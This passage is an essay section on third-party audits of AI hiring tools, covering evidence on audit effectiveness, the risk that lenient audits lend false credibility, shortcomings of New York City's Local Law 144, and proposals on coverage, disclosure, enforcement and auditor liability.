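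In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues compared the outcomes of audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, campaign groups, academics and consultancies. Only some of the audits led to accountability, such as a changed product or a legal case. Whether they did depended on their design, methods and institutional setting, including whether anyone was able and willing to act on the findings.

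This fits the other evidence. The polluting factories in Gujarat faced a regulator that could punish them, and the facial analysis companies had customers who could read about the results in the news. But a review like this can't separate the effect of an audit from other causes of change. Journalists tend to investigate systems that people are already angry about, and that anger might have forced a change anyway. Raji also worked on both this review and the *Gender Shades* follow-up, so the two aren't fully independent.

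Newer work offers more evidence on what audits miss than on what they change. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. There is especially little evidence on how buyers respond to audits. A useful experiment would be to show purchasing managers the same product with a strict audit, a lenient audit or no audit, and test whether they can tell the difference.

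### Whether audits lend false credibility

Critics argue that a weak audit is worse than none because it makes a bad product look safe. They are right when an employer skips its own test because of a lenient audit. Suppose 70 of every 100 hiring tools are good, and a lenient audit passes all 70 along with 24 of the 30 bad ones. Of the tools that pass, 74% are good, compared with 70% of all tools, so the buyer learns little from a pass. If a strict audit passed the same 70 and only three bad tools, the figure would be 96%.

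The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the main ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. An assessment must avoid all three problems to be worth having, and Local Law 144 does poorly on each. The calculation it requires doesn't account for how recruiters use a ranking and leaves out age and disability, and the law sets no threshold at which a tool fails.

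Even weak audits have some value, but only if people can read them. Without them, buyers would have only the vendor's own claims. Published audits also give critics something to examine. The state's auditors found their 17 potential problems at companies that had published audits, and could say much less about the other companies.

Defenders of auditing usually propose to fix it, starting with which systems it covers. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This would remove the easiest way for employers to avoid the law. It would also cover some tools that barely influence decisions, and small employers would have to pay for those audits too.

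The researchers also want employers to send their audits to a central register in a common format, and to report how the human alternative performs. NTIA's *Independent evaluations* makes a similar case for disclosing an audit's scope and method, particularly while auditors have no agreed standards. But a duty to publish gives employers more reason to stay silent about bad results. The city could reduce this problem by requiring every large employer to file a short statement each year, even if only to say that it uses no such tool or to explain why its tool is not covered. Anyone could then see that an employer with no statement was in breach.

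Enforcement is harder to fix because it requires staff who understand the tools, as well as fines large enough to make withholding audit results more expensive than publishing them. Some protection from lawsuits might persuade employers to publish, but it could take away a rejected applicant's best chance of compensation. It seems fairer to limit that protection, for example to employers that publish a bad result and correct the fault within a few months.

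Making auditors liable for false assurance, as they are in finance, would give them a reason to be strict, but it could also make audits narrower. One commenter to NTIA thought auditors facing such liability should stay close to yes-or-no questions. Few auditors would then risk an opinion on whether an employer's hiring is fair, which is what a rejected applicant wants to know.
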